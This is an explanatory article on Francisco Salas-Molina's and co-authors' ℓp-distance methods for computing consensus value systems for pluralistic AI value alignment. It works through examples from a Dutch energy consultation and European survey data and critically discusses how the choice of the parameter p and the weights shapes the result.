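# Francisco Salas-Molina on aggregating value systems for value-aligned decision support

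## Salas-Molina's research and the problem of combining people's values

Francisco Salas-Molina is an engineer by training who works in the economics and social sciences department of the Universitat Politècnica de València at Alcoy, in eastern Spain. His field is multicriteria decision making, the part of operational research that deals with choices between conflicting goals. He and colleagues at other institutions, including IIIA-CSIC, a public artificial intelligence institute near Barcelona, have published methods for combining many people's values into one compromise that a policymaker or an AI system could follow.

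In *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making*, published in a journal in 2023 and posted as a preprint in 2024, Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar give the example of a council that can build a parking lot or a bike lane. Most residents drive and would gain from the parking lot. The cyclists, who are fewer and worse off, would gain from the lane. The council needs a way to decide whose priorities to follow, and so do the designers of an AI system that advises it. The system will embody some answer even if its designers never discuss the question.

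### Whose values an AI system should follow

The papers' statement of the problem comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), by Iason Gabriel of the AI company DeepMind. Gabriel splits value alignment, the task of making AI systems act in accordance with human values, into a technical part (how to build values into a machine reliably) and a normative part (which values to build in). He doubts that engineers can finish the technical part first and add the values later, because a system that learns by maximising a reward suits moral theories that also maximise something, such as utilitarianism, better than it suits theories built on rights.

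Gabriel also does not think that data can settle the normative part. A system that learns from people's behaviour still needs someone to decide whose behaviour counts, and people make mistakes, act against their own interests and sometimes want to hurt others. Gabriel considers six possible targets for alignment, from literal instructions to values, and favours values. In practice that means people's beliefs about value, which differ. Gabriel therefore aims to find fair principles that people could endorse on reflection while still disagreeing about morality, and sets aside the task of finding the one true moral theory and building it into a system.

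In *Aggregating value systems for decision support*, Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues (2024) describe the problem of aligning an AI system with a group of people who hold different value systems. They call this pluralistic value alignment and credit the problem to Gabriel. They point out that most earlier research assumed a single value system, and they propose computing one from the group's different systems. This is narrower than what Gabriel asks for, because even if a computed compromise may be a good candidate for a fair principle, the people whose values went into it still have to accept it.

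The word "value system" has a precise meaning in this work. A value is a principle that a society holds dear and that bears on ethical choices, such as safety or freedom. A value system has four parts:

1. a set of values that matter to the question at hand;
2. a set of options, such as policies or actions;
3. a person's view of which options serve which values, and which work against them;
4. that person's ranking or weighing of the values.

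Suppose the values in the council's case are safety and convenience, and the options are the lane and the parking lot. One resident thinks the lane serves safety because it keeps cyclists out of traffic. A neighbour thinks it harms safety because cyclists will ride fast past a school gate. Both may put safety first and still want opposite things. A third resident agrees with the first about what the lane would do but cares more about convenience. A ranking of values alone would show the third resident's disagreement but not the neighbour's, so Lera-Leri and colleagues include the third part. They give the example of funerals, where Western mourners show respect by wearing black, while Asian cultures favour white. They include the options because priorities shift with the situation. Someone who normally puts freedom above safety may reverse the order in a pandemic.

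A consensus value system is the single value system closest to all the individual ones, and it depends on how closeness is measured. Suppose five residents each mark, from 0 to 10, how strongly safety should outrank convenience. Four write 2 and one writes 10. The utilitarian consensus minimises the sum of disagreements. Here it is 2, which leaves one person 8 points away and everyone else in full agreement. The egalitarian consensus minimises the largest disagreement. Here it is 6, which leaves everyone 4 points away, 20 in total. A number p, from 1 (utilitarian) to infinity (egalitarian), selects one of these or a compromise between them. The papers call the chosen p an "ethical principle".

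They trace the two ends of the scale to Jeremy Bentham and John Rawls, and I would not lean on the names too hard.

In this model, the worst-off resident is the one whose opinion lies furthest from the result. That resident may live comfortably, whereas Rawls's worst-off are people whose lives go badly.

### From corporate cash to group decisions

Salas-Molina came to this problem from company finance. According to Parolas Languages, which publishes his popular mathematics books, he has degrees in industrial electronics and industrial organisation engineering, and a master's in business creation. Around 2017 he was director of research and development and information systems at Hilaturas Ferre, a textile firm in Banyeres de Mariola, by his own description in *Un método empírico para la selección de modelos de gestión de tesorería*, a short abstract on choosing cash management models.

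His doctoral thesis, *Data-driven decision-making and its application to the corporate cash management problem* (2017), is about how much money a company should keep in the bank. Idle cash earns nothing, too little cash leaves bills unpaid, and every transfer to or from an investment account incurs a fee. Cash flow forecasts are never exact, so a treasurer must consider risk as well as cost. Salas Molina measured a policy's cost by its daily average and its risk by how much the daily cost varied. In tests on cash flows from 54 small and medium Spanish companies, one of his models cut the combined loss by more than 20 per cent compared with doing nothing, even when forecast errors were 40 per cent as large as the usual variation in cash flow.

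Three people advised the thesis: Juan A. Rodríguez-Aguilar of IIIA, Francisco J. Martin of the machine-learning company BigML, and Pablo Díaz García of the Universitat Politècnica de València. Rodríguez-Aguilar also co-authored all the later papers on shared value and consensus.

The technique that carried over was compromise programming, a way of settling conflicts between goals that Zeleny and Yu introduced in 1973. Low cost and low risk, for example, are both desirable, but usually no policy achieves the minimum of both. Compromise programming starts from the unattainable "ideal point", where every goal is at its best, and picks the feasible policy at the smallest weighted distance from it. The method needs little change to work for a group of people. The judgements of many individuals replace the ideal point, and the task is to find the one point nearest to all of them.

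An intermediate stage survives in Salas-Molina, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Bistaffa (2020), in *Shared value economics*. "Shared value" is a term from the management writers Michael Porter and Mark Kramer for business policies that make a company more competitive while improving conditions in the communities around it. Critics had called the idea vague. The three authors tried to make it exact by assuming that shared value can be measured and then laying down three axioms:

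- **Coalition formation:** shared value results from a coalition, so a single agent cannot create it alone.
- **Sustainability:** the value of a coalition depends on at least one economic and one social measure, with environmental effects counted as social.
- **Consistency:** conclusions follow by logical deduction, and others can test them in practice.

The third is really a rule of method, and it serves to introduce compromise programming. The distance used there has a parameter that runs from 1, which favours the greatest total achievement, to infinity, which favours the greatest balance between the parties. This parameter plays the same role as p in the consensus paper, which appeared three years later.

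Their worked example also shows a limit of this kind of reasoning. A law firm pays women less than men for the same work. The employees want equal pay, the firm wants profit, and in the simplest version each gain for one is an equal loss for the other. If both sides have the same bargaining power, the balanced solution is for women to earn half of what men earn. If the employees have four times the firm's power, it rises to 80 per cent. The authors call it a "paradox of equality" that a well-balanced solution never reaches full equality. A less charitable reading is that equal pay should not have been open to bargaining. Gabriel describes rights as claims that resist aggregation, but a distance formula by default aggregates everything entered into it.

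The meaning of the weights in these formulas changed over time. In the thesis they express how much a treasurer minds cost compared with risk. In the 2020 paper they express bargaining power, a fact about the world that an outside analyst observes. In the consensus papers they are social influence weights, which set how much each person, group or country counts. Somebody has to choose these weights and defend making one citizen count for more than another.

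Salas-Molina's affiliation was the Universitat de València when *Shared value economics* appeared in June 2020, and Alcoy by the time of the 2023 journal version of the consensus paper. Cash management has remained his main subject. About half of the roughly twenty journal articles on his page in RePEc, an index of economics research, are about it, and only one is about group consensus.

### The method's origins and its authors

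Salas-Molina and his co-authors credit the idea of finding a consensus by minimising distance to Jacinto González-Pachón and Carlos Romero, who developed it in a series of papers between 1999 and 2016. González-Pachón and Romero showed that one distance function could handle complete rankings, partial rankings in which people leave some options uncompared, and graded comparisons between pairs of options. They also gave ethical interpretations of p = 1 and p = ∞.

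González-Pachón and Romero could compute only the cases p = 1 and p = ∞ because they used goal programming, which minimises deviations from a set of targets. They split each disagreement into two quantities, one for judgements above the consensus and one for judgements below it. When p = 1, the goal is to minimise the sum of these quantities, which linear programming handles easily. When p = ∞, one adds a single unknown that no person's disagreement may exceed and makes it as small as possible, which is also a linear problem. For values in between, the disagreements are raised to the power p, so the problem is no longer linear and goal programming becomes too demanding to compute. Salas-Molina and colleagues removed this limit by recasting the task as a standard convex optimisation problem.

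González-Pachón and Romero also had a third principle, which they associated with Karl Marx, that everyone's weighted disagreement with the consensus should be equal. Usually no consensus satisfies that condition, so they approximated it. They also combined all three principles using adjustable weights. Lera-Leri and colleagues leave out the Marxian principle because it so often has no solution.

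Lera-Leri, Bistaffa, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar first applied this mathematics to whole value systems in a 2022 conference paper, *Towards pluralistic value alignment*, which Salas-Molina did not co-write. He led the 2023 paper, which deals with group preferences in general and allows several ethical principles to be combined in one calculation. In 2024 he was the last of eight authors on the paper that extended the 2022 work to contextual value systems and tried it on survey data.

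That paper's contribution statement lists Salas-Molina for methodology and for reviewing and editing the text. Lera-Leri and Liscio have the fullest entries, covering conception, software, data curation and the first draft as well as methodology. The 2023 model can fairly be called Salas-Molina's, with two co-authors, but the method for aggregating value systems is mainly the work of Lera-Leri and the group around IIIA.

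### Stated views on AI

Salas-Molina's views on AI appear in co-authored papers, so they are hard to separate from those of his colleagues. He has also written a popular book on Alan Turing that discusses whether machines can think, but the Parolas Languages description of the book doesn't include his answer.

The 2024 paper discusses AI the most. Its eight authors want trustworthy systems that abide by human values and can cope with differences between people's values. They describe aggregation as a fundamental step towards AI that aligns with a group. They leave the choice of ethical principle to a human decision-maker, and their calculations show what the majority and the minority would each give up under that principle.

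The 2023 paper is mostly about public decisions, and an early example is Barcelona's online platform for citizen participation. In closing remarks on value alignment, Salas-Molina and colleagues write that their work "opens the door to collective ethics", meaning that members of a group may differ over how to compromise as well as over what they want. One faction might prefer the smallest total disagreement while another prefers the best outcome for the outlier, and the calculation can give weight to both. They argue that policymakers need to consider citizens' values when developing and explaining policies, and they leave the practical use of their tools to future work.

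## How to compute a consensus value system

Lera-Leri and colleagues published a four-step procedure in 2024. Whoever runs the consultation first fixes the values and options, which are the same for all participants. The second step is to estimate each participant's value system from their answers. The third step combines the participants' views on which options serve which values, and the fourth uses the same formula to combine their priorities among the values.

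### Fixing the values and options

The first of the paper's two examples is a Participatory Value Evaluation (PVE), a type of public consultation on policy options. In this one, held in April and May 2020, 1,376 residents of the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân divided 100 points among six options for local energy policy and could write a reason for each option they supported.

Four annotators marked every keyword in those motivations that expressed a value and agreed on a list of 18 values. Siebert, Liscio and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating Value Preferences in a Hybrid Participatory System*, kept the five that came up at least 250 times: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and self-determination. The other thirteen were excluded before aggregation, even if they mattered a lot to the residents who wrote about them.

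Resident i's value system is ⟨V, O, VOᵢ, Rᵢ⟩, where V is the set of values and O is the set of options, both shared by all residents. The value-option matrix VOᵢ has a row for each value and a column for each option. A cell contains 1 if the resident considers the value relevant to the option, and 0 otherwise. Rᵢ is the resident's ranking of all the values, which may contain ties.

A matrix of ones and zeros is a crude record of what people think. The neighbour in the earlier example, who believes a bike lane would harm safety, can't express that in the matrix because a 0 means only that safety is not a reason for the lane.

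### Estimating one resident's value system

When a resident's points and written reasons suggest different priorities, Siebert and colleagues give priority to the reasons. They rely on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's thesis that "valuing is deliberatively consequential", meaning that people who value something treat it as a reason when they decide. What they value should therefore appear when they explain the decision.

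Everyone starts with the same matrix. A cell is 1 if at least 20 motivations, across all participants, connect that value with that option. Three corrections then adapt the matrix and the ranking to the individual:

- **MO** deals with motivations that conflict with each other. Suppose the matrix has both nature and cooperation as relevant to options 4 and 6, and a resident cites only nature for option 4 and only cooperation for option 6. The first motivation suggests that nature matters more, the second that cooperation does. MO puts a 0 in each column for the value the resident left out.
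- **MC** deals with motivations that conflict with the points. Suppose the matrix connects option 5 with cost-effectiveness but not with cooperation, and a resident who supports option 5 cites cooperation. MC sets cost-effectiveness to 0 for that option. Lera-Leri and colleagues also set cooperation to 1, a change that is not in the original algorithm.
- **TB** breaks ties. If two values finish level and the resident's motivations mention only one of them, that one goes first.

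The score of a value is the sum of the points that the resident gave to the options connected with it. Lera-Leri and colleagues illustrate this with a resident who divides the points 30, 40, 10, 20, 0, 0:

| | 1. Municipality leads | 2. Residents do it themselves | 3. Market decides | 4. A few large sites | 5. Energy storage | 6. Major supplier | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Points** | 30 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 0 | 0 | |
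| Cost-effectiveness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100 |
| Nature and landscape | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 90 |
| Leadership | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 80 |
| Self-determination | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 70 |

Nature, for instance, scores 30 + 40 + 20 = 90. Leadership and cooperation tie at 80. If the resident mentions cooperation in a motivation but never mentions leadership, TB ranks cooperation third and leadership fourth.

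The 0 for cooperation under option 4 matters because a 1 would raise cooperation to 100, tying it with cost-effectiveness. The starting matrix in the 2022 and 2024 papers has a 1 there, but this looks like a mistake, because only 17 motivations connect cooperation with option 4 and the threshold is 20. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024), the extended version of the estimation study, has a 0.

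Cost-effectiveness comes first in this example mainly because the starting matrix connects it with all six options. Before any correction, it therefore scores 100 for every resident, however they divide their points. Based on the points alone, every resident would seem to care about cost-effectiveness at least as much as about any other value.

To test the corrected estimates, Siebert and colleagues asked two people who knew the consultation to read residents' answers and judge which of two values mattered more to each resident. On the pairs where the two evaluators agreed, the combined method matched them 3.31 times as well as the points alone did. Liscio and colleagues later put the figure at 2.64. I think these results are encouraging but weak evidence, since the evaluators agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made, and nobody asked the residents themselves.

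Counting how often a resident's written motivations mention each value did almost as well as the combined method. Most of the combined method's performance seems to come from these motivations, but 500 of the 1,376 participants wrote none.

Labeling the values in thousands of motivations by hand is slow, so Liscio and colleagues also trained a Dutch language model to do it. It scored 0.64 on a scale where 1 means no missed or false labels. They then simulated having residents check the model's labels, starting with the residents whose points and reasons differed most. This order did not clearly beat choosing residents at random.

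### Grades for countries

For their second example, Lera-Leri and colleagues treat each country in the European Values Study (EVS), a large survey of people's values, as a single participant. Here each cell of the matrix holds a grade from −1 to 1, showing how strongly an action such as divorce works against a value or promotes it. The neighbour's view of the bike lane would be a negative number in this version.

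A table of pairwise preferences replaces the ranking. Each preference is a number from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means indifference. Georgia's preference for religiosity over permissiveness is 0.94, and Germany's is 0.36. A ranking would show that the two countries order these values differently, but not how strong each preference is.

The 0.94 is the share of Georgians who consider religion important in their lives, but the authors treat it as the strength of the country's preference. A country where 60 per cent of people care intensely about religion would get the same grade as one where 60 per cent care mildly.

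The graded format comes from the 2022 conference paper, in which Lera-Leri and colleagues gave every action two grades per value, one for doing it and one for not doing it. The 2024 version keeps only the grade for doing it.

### From disagreement to regression

Once everyone's matrix and priorities are lists of numbers, the third and fourth steps both look for the list closest to all of them. The measure of closeness is the weighted ℓp distance:

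Uₚ = ( Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ · |tᵢⱼ − xⱼ|ᵖ )^(1/p)

Here tᵢⱼ is person i's number for item j. In step 3 an item is a cell of the matrix, and in step 4 it is a value's place in the ranking or a pairwise preference. The unknown xⱼ is the consensus on that item, and wᵢ is the person's social influence weight. The gap |tᵢⱼ − xⱼ| is the residual. The power p sets how much large residuals matter. A residual of 6 counts 6 times as much as a residual of 1 when p = 1, 36 times when p = 2, and 216 times when p = 3.

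Lera-Leri and colleagues prove that minimising this distance is the same as solving the standard ℓp-regression problem, which is to minimise ‖Ax − b‖ₚ. To compute ‖Ax − b‖ₚ, one raises the absolute value of each entry of Ax − b to the power p, adds the results, and takes the p-th root.

An example with two people and two values shows why the theorem holds. Ana gives safety a 3 and convenience a 7. Ben gives safety a 5 and convenience a 1. Both people have weight 1, and the consensus marks are x₁ for safety and x₂ for convenience.

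| Judgement | Row of A | Entry of b | Entry of Ax − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana on safety | 1, 0 | 3 | x₁ − 3 |
| Ana on convenience | 0, 1 | 7 | x₂ − 7 |
| Ben on safety | 1, 0 | 5 | x₁ − 5 |
| Ben on convenience | 0, 1 | 1 | x₂ − 1 |

Ana's two rows of A form an identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and so do Ben's. Because A stacks one identity matrix per person, Ax repeats the consensus x once for each person. Subtracting b, the list of everybody's answers, gives the gaps in the distance formula.

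To include weights, one multiplies each person's rows of A and entries of b by w^(1/p), where w is that person's weight. Each residual, once raised to the power p, is then multiplied by w. If Ana has weight 4 and p = 2, her rows and entries double, so her squared residuals count four times.

In this case the problem is easier than it looks from the theorem. Each consensus mark appears only in the rows for its own item, so for any finite p the calculation splits into a separate small problem for each item. The general form is more useful when the items are linked. Salas-Molina and colleagues' 2023 model allows for constraints that link them, for example that the places in a consensus ranking must add up to the same total as in an ordinary ranking. Their method of combining several values of p also links the items.

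Steps 3 and 4 also run separately, so the consensus ranking may not follow from the consensus matrix, even though each resident's ranking follows from that resident's own matrix and points. The result can be a combination that no participant holds.

### Solving it for each p

Suppose five people give a single item the marks 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9, and all have equal weight.

| p | Consensus | Largest residual | Average residual |
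|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 (the median) | 7 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 3 (the mean) | 6 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 3.97 | 5.03 | 2.98 |
| ∞ | 5 (midpoint of the extremes) | 4 | 3.6 |

At p = 1, moving the consensus from 2 to 3 would bring it one point closer to the outlier but one point further from the four other people, so it stays at 2. At p = ∞, only the 1s and the 9 affect the consensus. The outlier gains influence as p rises. Raising the 9 to a 10 does not change the median, but it raises the mean by 0.2 and the midpoint by 0.5.

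Lera-Leri and colleagues use linear programming for p = 1 and p = ∞, as González-Pachón and Romero's approach already allowed. For p = 2, the exact solution is x = (AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀb. Because A consists of stacked identity matrices, this formula reduces to the weighted mean of everyone's answers, which needs no special software.

Every other value of p needs repeated approximation. The authors use iteratively reweighted least squares, which turns the problem into a series of weighted means. The method starts from the ordinary mean. In each round, it computes the residuals, weights each judgement by its residual raised to the power p − 2, and replaces the old mean with the new weighted mean. For p above 2, this pulls the result towards the outliers.

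The simple version can fail, as the five marks show. For p = 3, each temporary weight equals the residual. Starting from the mean of 3, the residuals are 2, 2, 1, 1 and 6, and the weighted mean is 62/12, or about 5.17. The next weighted mean is exactly 3, so the calculation alternates between these two values forever. Moving only half the proposed distance at each step fixes this example. The first step gives 4.08 and the second gives 3.97, which is correct to two decimals.

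Adil, Peng and Sachdeva (2019) solve this problem in *Fast, Provably convergent IRLS Algorithm for p-norm Linear Regression*. Their algorithm adds a small amount to every temporary weight and then searches for the best distance to move. Lera-Leri and colleagues use this algorithm and describe it as certain to converge for any p, but the proof by Adil and colleagues only covers p from 2 upwards. That is enough for the 2024 paper, which defines p as a whole number, but not for a user who wants p = 1.5. Salas-Molina and colleagues instead use second-order cone programming, which handles fractional values of p as well as constraints.

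The consensus may not be unique when p = 1 or p = ∞. With equal weights and p = 1, any safety mark from 3 to 5 is equally good for Ana and Ben. At p = ∞, only the largest residual counts. It comes from convenience, where the best mark is 4 and both people are 3 points away. Safety can then be anywhere from 2 to 6 without increasing the largest residual, and that range includes marks lower and higher than either of them gave. Unless someone adds a rule, such as taking the midpoint for every item, the software's choice among the tied answers will be arbitrary.

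### Two ways of weighting people

The 2023 and 2024 papers weight the residuals differently. Lera-Leri and colleagues raise each residual to the power p, then multiply the result by the weight w. Salas-Molina and colleagues multiply the result by w to the power p instead. The two versions agree when p = 1 or when everyone has the same weight. Otherwise they can give quite different answers.

For the same marks of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9, at p = ∞, the weights have no effect in the 2024 version, and the consensus is always 5. In the 2023 version, the weights still affect the consensus. It is 3 if each of the four people in the majority has weight 3 and the outlier has weight 1, and 7 if the outlier has weight 3 and the others have weight 1.

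The 2024 formula suits weights that represent numbers of people. For any finite p, giving someone a weight of 3 has the same effect as adding two more people with identical answers. At p = ∞ the weights have no effect, because the largest disagreement is the same size however many people hold the extreme view.

In the 2023 formula, a weight of 3 triples the person's residual itself. That makes sense if the weight expresses how much someone has at stake, as with a resident who would live next to the new parking lot. It works badly if the weights represent populations, because at p = 2 the formula squares them, and a country with ten times the population of another would count a hundred times as much.

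The 2024 formula is therefore the better choice for someone who wants countries to count by population, but its weights matter less as p rises. At p = 10, a weight of 3 increases a country's residuals by only about 12 per cent compared with a weight of 1. Raising p to protect a dissenting minority also gradually weakens the population weights, until at p = ∞ the smallest country has as much influence as the largest.

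## What the Dutch and European data show about choosing an ethical principle

Lera-Leri and colleagues computed one consensus from the Dutch energy consultation and another from the European survey, each at several settings of p. In both cases, the choice of p affects which value ranks first, and extreme settings can leave a decision-maker with no usable result.

### The Dutch ranking of values

The Dutch participants were not a random sample. In the original report on the consultation, *1376 inwoners van Súdwest-Fryslân over het toekomstige energiebeleid van hun gemeente*, Spruit and Mouter (2020) describe recruiting people through newspapers, social media, letters to 10,000 households and a panel agency. Young people were underrepresented, and people who joined on their own initiative gave slightly more points to "residents do it themselves" than people from the random sample did. Lera-Leri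 and colleagues aggregated 795 value systems from the 1,376 participants and gave each a weight of 1, although different weights could have compensated for the low share of young people.

The five values in the aggregation do not include fairness, so no choice of p can take it into account. Spruit and Mouter include worries about an unfair split of benefits and burdens among their six main conclusions, and 14 per cent of the participants who described their worries raised the subject. But residents mentioned fairness much less when they explained their points.

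The table shows the consensus position of each value, where 1 is the highest priority and 5 the lowest. Positions can be fractions, and the authors treat two values as tied if their positions differ by 0.05 or less.

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
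| 3 | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The order is the same for every tested value of p from 2 to 10: cost-effectiveness, then nature, then the other three tied. The gaps shrink as p increases, but a council that needs only the order can use any of these values.

At p = 1, the consensus is the median, which here falls on a whole position, so cost-effectiveness and nature tie even though cost-effectiveness has the better average position. At p = ∞, the consensus is halfway between a value's highest and lowest positions. All five values tie at third because each has at least one resident who ranks it first and another who ranks it fifth. Those two rankings are enough to place a value third, however the other 793 residents rank it.

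### Yes-or-no answers

The residents' value-option matrices contain only ones and zeros, so at p = 2 each cell of the consensus is the share of residents with a 1 in that cell. In the three highest cells, 45.2 per cent of residents connect leadership with the municipality taking charge, 39.6 per cent connect self-determination with residents doing it themselves, and 34.9 per cent connect nature with a few large sites. The next highest share is 17.7 per cent.

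No cell reaches 50 per cent, so the median is 0 everywhere and the consensus at p = 1 is a matrix of zeros. Read literally, this matrix means that no value is a reason for any option, so it is of no use to a council. The consensus at p = ∞ is of no use either, because at least one resident has a 1 and at least one has a 0 in every cell, which makes every cell 0.5.

Only the values of p in between are informative, and they all contain the same information. If everyone has equal weight and a share s of residents have a 1 in some cell, the consensus x is the number that minimises s(1 − x)ᵖ + (1 − s)xᵖ. Setting the derivative to zero gives

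x / (1 − x) = (s / (1 − s))^(1/(p − 1))

A larger share always gives a larger x, so changing p never changes the order of the cells. A higher p only pushes them all towards 0.5:

| Connection | p = 2 | p = 3 | p = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leadership, municipality leads | 0.452 | 0.476 | 0.495 |
| Nature, a few large sites | 0.349 | 0.423 | 0.483 |
| Leadership, major energy supplier | 0.004 | 0.060 | 0.351 |

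Three of the 795 residents made the connection in the last row. At p = 10, its score is about 70 per cent of the score for the most common connection. For data like these, a decision-maker may as well use the percentages.

Many of the zeros probably mean only that residents wrote nothing on the point. The consultation asked participants to explain only the options they had given points to, and 58 per cent gave none to becoming a major energy supplier. The starting matrix has a 1 for cost-effectiveness under that option, but only 7.5 per cent of the aggregated matrices do. The aggregated matrices therefore seem to record little beyond what residents wrote down. If so, the zeros at p = 1 mostly reflect short answers, and residents may see many more connections than they mentioned.

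### Religiosity and permissiveness in 34 countries

For the European example, Lera-Leri and colleagues compared religiosity and permissiveness in 34 countries. They used the survey question on the importance of religion, along with questions on whether divorce can be justified and whether homosexual couples are as good parents as other couples. They took each country's grades for religiosity from the answers of religious people and its grades for permissiveness from those of non-religious people.

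These grades are hard to interpret. The grade for religiosity and parenthood by homosexual couples is 0.29 in France and −0.71 in Georgia. The survey only shows that religious French people tend to accept such parenthood, but by the definition of a value system, the French grade should mean that it promotes religiosity.

The authors computed each consensus once with equal weights and once with weights proportional to population. In the table, a preference above 0.5 means religiosity ranks first.

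| p | Preference for religiosity, equal weights | Preference for religiosity, population weights | Permissiveness grade for parenthood by homosexual couples, population weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 | 0.187 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 | 0.059 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 | 0.015 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 | −0.077 |

With population weights, permissiveness comes first at p = 1 and p = 2, and religiosity comes first from p = 3. The grade for parenthood by homosexual couples changes from positive to negative. The choice of weights can matter just as much as p, because switching from population weights to equal weights at p = 1 also puts religiosity first. Some margins are tiny, though, and values of 0.495 or 0.504 are close to indifference.

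The population-weighted mean of 0.495 is roughly the share of all people in the 34 countries who consider religion important, since each country's preference is a share of its people. Entering those people one by one, each as a yes or a no, would have given a consensus of 0 at p = 1 and 0.5 at p = ∞, for the same reason as in the Dutch matrices. Treating each country as one participant gives more varied results but hides the disagreement within countries.

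The egalitarian consensus is 0.58, the midpoint between the strongest preference for religiosity (Georgia, 0.94) and the weakest (Czechia, 0.22). Any other country, including Germany and France (both 0.36) and Britain (0.38), could move anywhere between those two extremes without changing the consensus. Compared with the population-weighted result at p = 1, the egalitarian consensus reduces Georgia's residual from about 0.50 to 0.36 and increases Germany's from 0.08 to 0.22.

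The egalitarian grades for divorce and parenthood are less certain, because several answers can tie at p = ∞.

### The authors' guidance for choosing p

Lera-Leri and colleagues suggest that decision-makers start by finding the transition point and the limit point on the scale of p, but they do not recommend a particular value. At the transition point, the consensus is equally far from the utilitarian and egalitarian ones. Past the limit point, they treat the consensus as practically the same as the egalitarian one.

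| Data | Transition point | Limit point |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch rankings | about 3 | 13 |
| Dutch value-option matrices | about 3 | 15 |
| European preferences | between 2 and 3 | 6 |
| European judgements of actions | between 2 and 3 | 7 |

The same p can be closer to the utilitarian end for people's priorities and closer to the egalitarian end for their views on which options serve which values. The authors therefore advise comparing the two transition points. The joint utilitarian zone is below both points, the joint egalitarian zone is above both, and the mixed zone between them is small in these two data sets.

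The limit point is less helpful than it sounds, because the consensus there may still be far from its value at p = ∞. It marks only where raising p by 1 reduces the minimised distance by less than a small fraction. By the formula above, the connection that three Dutch residents made would score 0.40 at p = 15, compared with 0.50 at p = ∞. In the rankings, extending the published trend puts cost-effectiveness at about 2.8 when p = 13, still ahead of nature, whereas the egalitarian ranking (p = ∞) has no order.

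The authors also use only whole numbers for p, so they skip the values between 1 and 2. In the European data with population weights, more than a third of the total shift towards religiosity happens between those two values.

They also suggest looking at the residuals. In the Dutch rankings, going from p = 1 to p = ∞ reduces the largest residual from 3.0 to 2.0 and raises the mean residual by up to 8 per cent. By this measure, the most distant residents gain a lot and the average resident loses little. But the ranking at p = ∞ puts all five values level, a loss of information that the residuals don't show.

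The tradeoff is much clearer in the value-option matrices. Moving from p = 1 to p = ∞ lowers the largest residual from 1.0 to 0.5, but the authors report that the mean rises about sevenfold. Their published matrix implies a smaller increase of about 5.4 times, from 0.093 (the share of ones) to 0.5. A decision-maker who follows the guidance should also check that the consensus still ranks some items above others.

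### What the labels can mean

González-Pachón and Romero (2011), in *The design of socially optimal decisions in a consensus scenario*, called the two ends of the scale a majority principle and respect for minority groups. They later used philosophers' names in *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles* (2016), which derived all three principles from one distance function.

Lera-Leri and colleagues use Bentham's name for p = 1, saying that it maximises total welfare, and Rawls's name for p = ∞, saying that it does the best for the worst-off member of society. They also note that earlier researchers had studied the formula's properties, such as treating all participants alike. Those properties are good reasons to use the formula, but they do not justify the names. The names would be justified only if a person's welfare fell as the consensus moved away from that person's opinion.

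Feigenbaum, Sethuraman and Ye (2013), in *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location*, make this assumption explicitly. They study where to put a public facility on a line, and define each person's loss as their distance from it. This is plausible for a library, which people have to travel to, but less so for opinions. A religious Georgian loses nothing when a European consensus comes out at 0.44 instead of 0.58, unless someone bases a policy on the number, and then the loss depends on the policy.

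In the example of the parking lot and the bike lane, Salas-Molina and colleagues treat the cyclists as the worst-off group. But if the most unusual answers came from a rich resident who wanted many more parking lots, p = ∞ would move the consensus towards that resident, and the cyclists might lose out.

The 2024 formula is also narrower than a concern for the worst-off person, because at p = ∞ it depends only on the largest gap on a single item. Suppose one resident is 3 points from the consensus on one item and agrees with it on four others, while another is 2 points away on all five. The first resident is the worst-off by this measure, although the second has a total disagreement of 10 points against 3. Salas-Molina and colleagues describe an earlier model by González-Pachón and Romero that adds up each person's gaps before comparing people, which is closer to a concern for the worst-off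 person.

On a more modest interpretation, a residual can stand for how much someone has to concede. This fits the mathematics better and requires no assumptions about welfare. A low p then keeps the total concession small, and a high p keeps the largest individual concession small. Flachs and De Smet (2026) make a similar distinction in *From Outranking Flow Scores to Linear Programs*, which studies how a group of decision-makers could come to agree on the same first choice. They measure how far each person would have to change their stated preferences and minimise either the total change or the largest individual change, calling the first result "efficient" and the second "fairer".

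Salas-Molina and colleagues can explain the meaning of only one other value of p, p = 2, which gives the residuals the smallest spread. They admit that the remaining values have "a complex semantic interpretation". In their own small data set, any p from 3 upwards gave much the same result as p = ∞, but for the Dutch rankings p = 3 gives a clear order and p = ∞ gives none.

Every finite p has a mechanical meaning, in that it sets how strongly distant opinions influence the consensus compared with close ones, but an ethical reason to prefer one strength to another is missing. Salas-Molina and colleagues compare p with a parameter that the economist Anthony Atkinson used to express how strongly a society dislikes inequality. Atkinson's parameter applies to incomes, which are a much better guide to how well off people are than the distances between their opinions.

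### Exaggerated answers

With any p above 1, people can gain by exaggerating. If the marks are 1, 1, 2, 2 and 9, the person who wants 9 can report 10 instead, which moves the mean and the midpoint closer to 9 but leaves the median unchanged. Feigenbaum and colleagues give a simpler example with one person at 0 and another at 1. For any p above 1, the best location is 0.5. If the person at 0 claims to be at −1, the best location becomes 0, where that person wants it.

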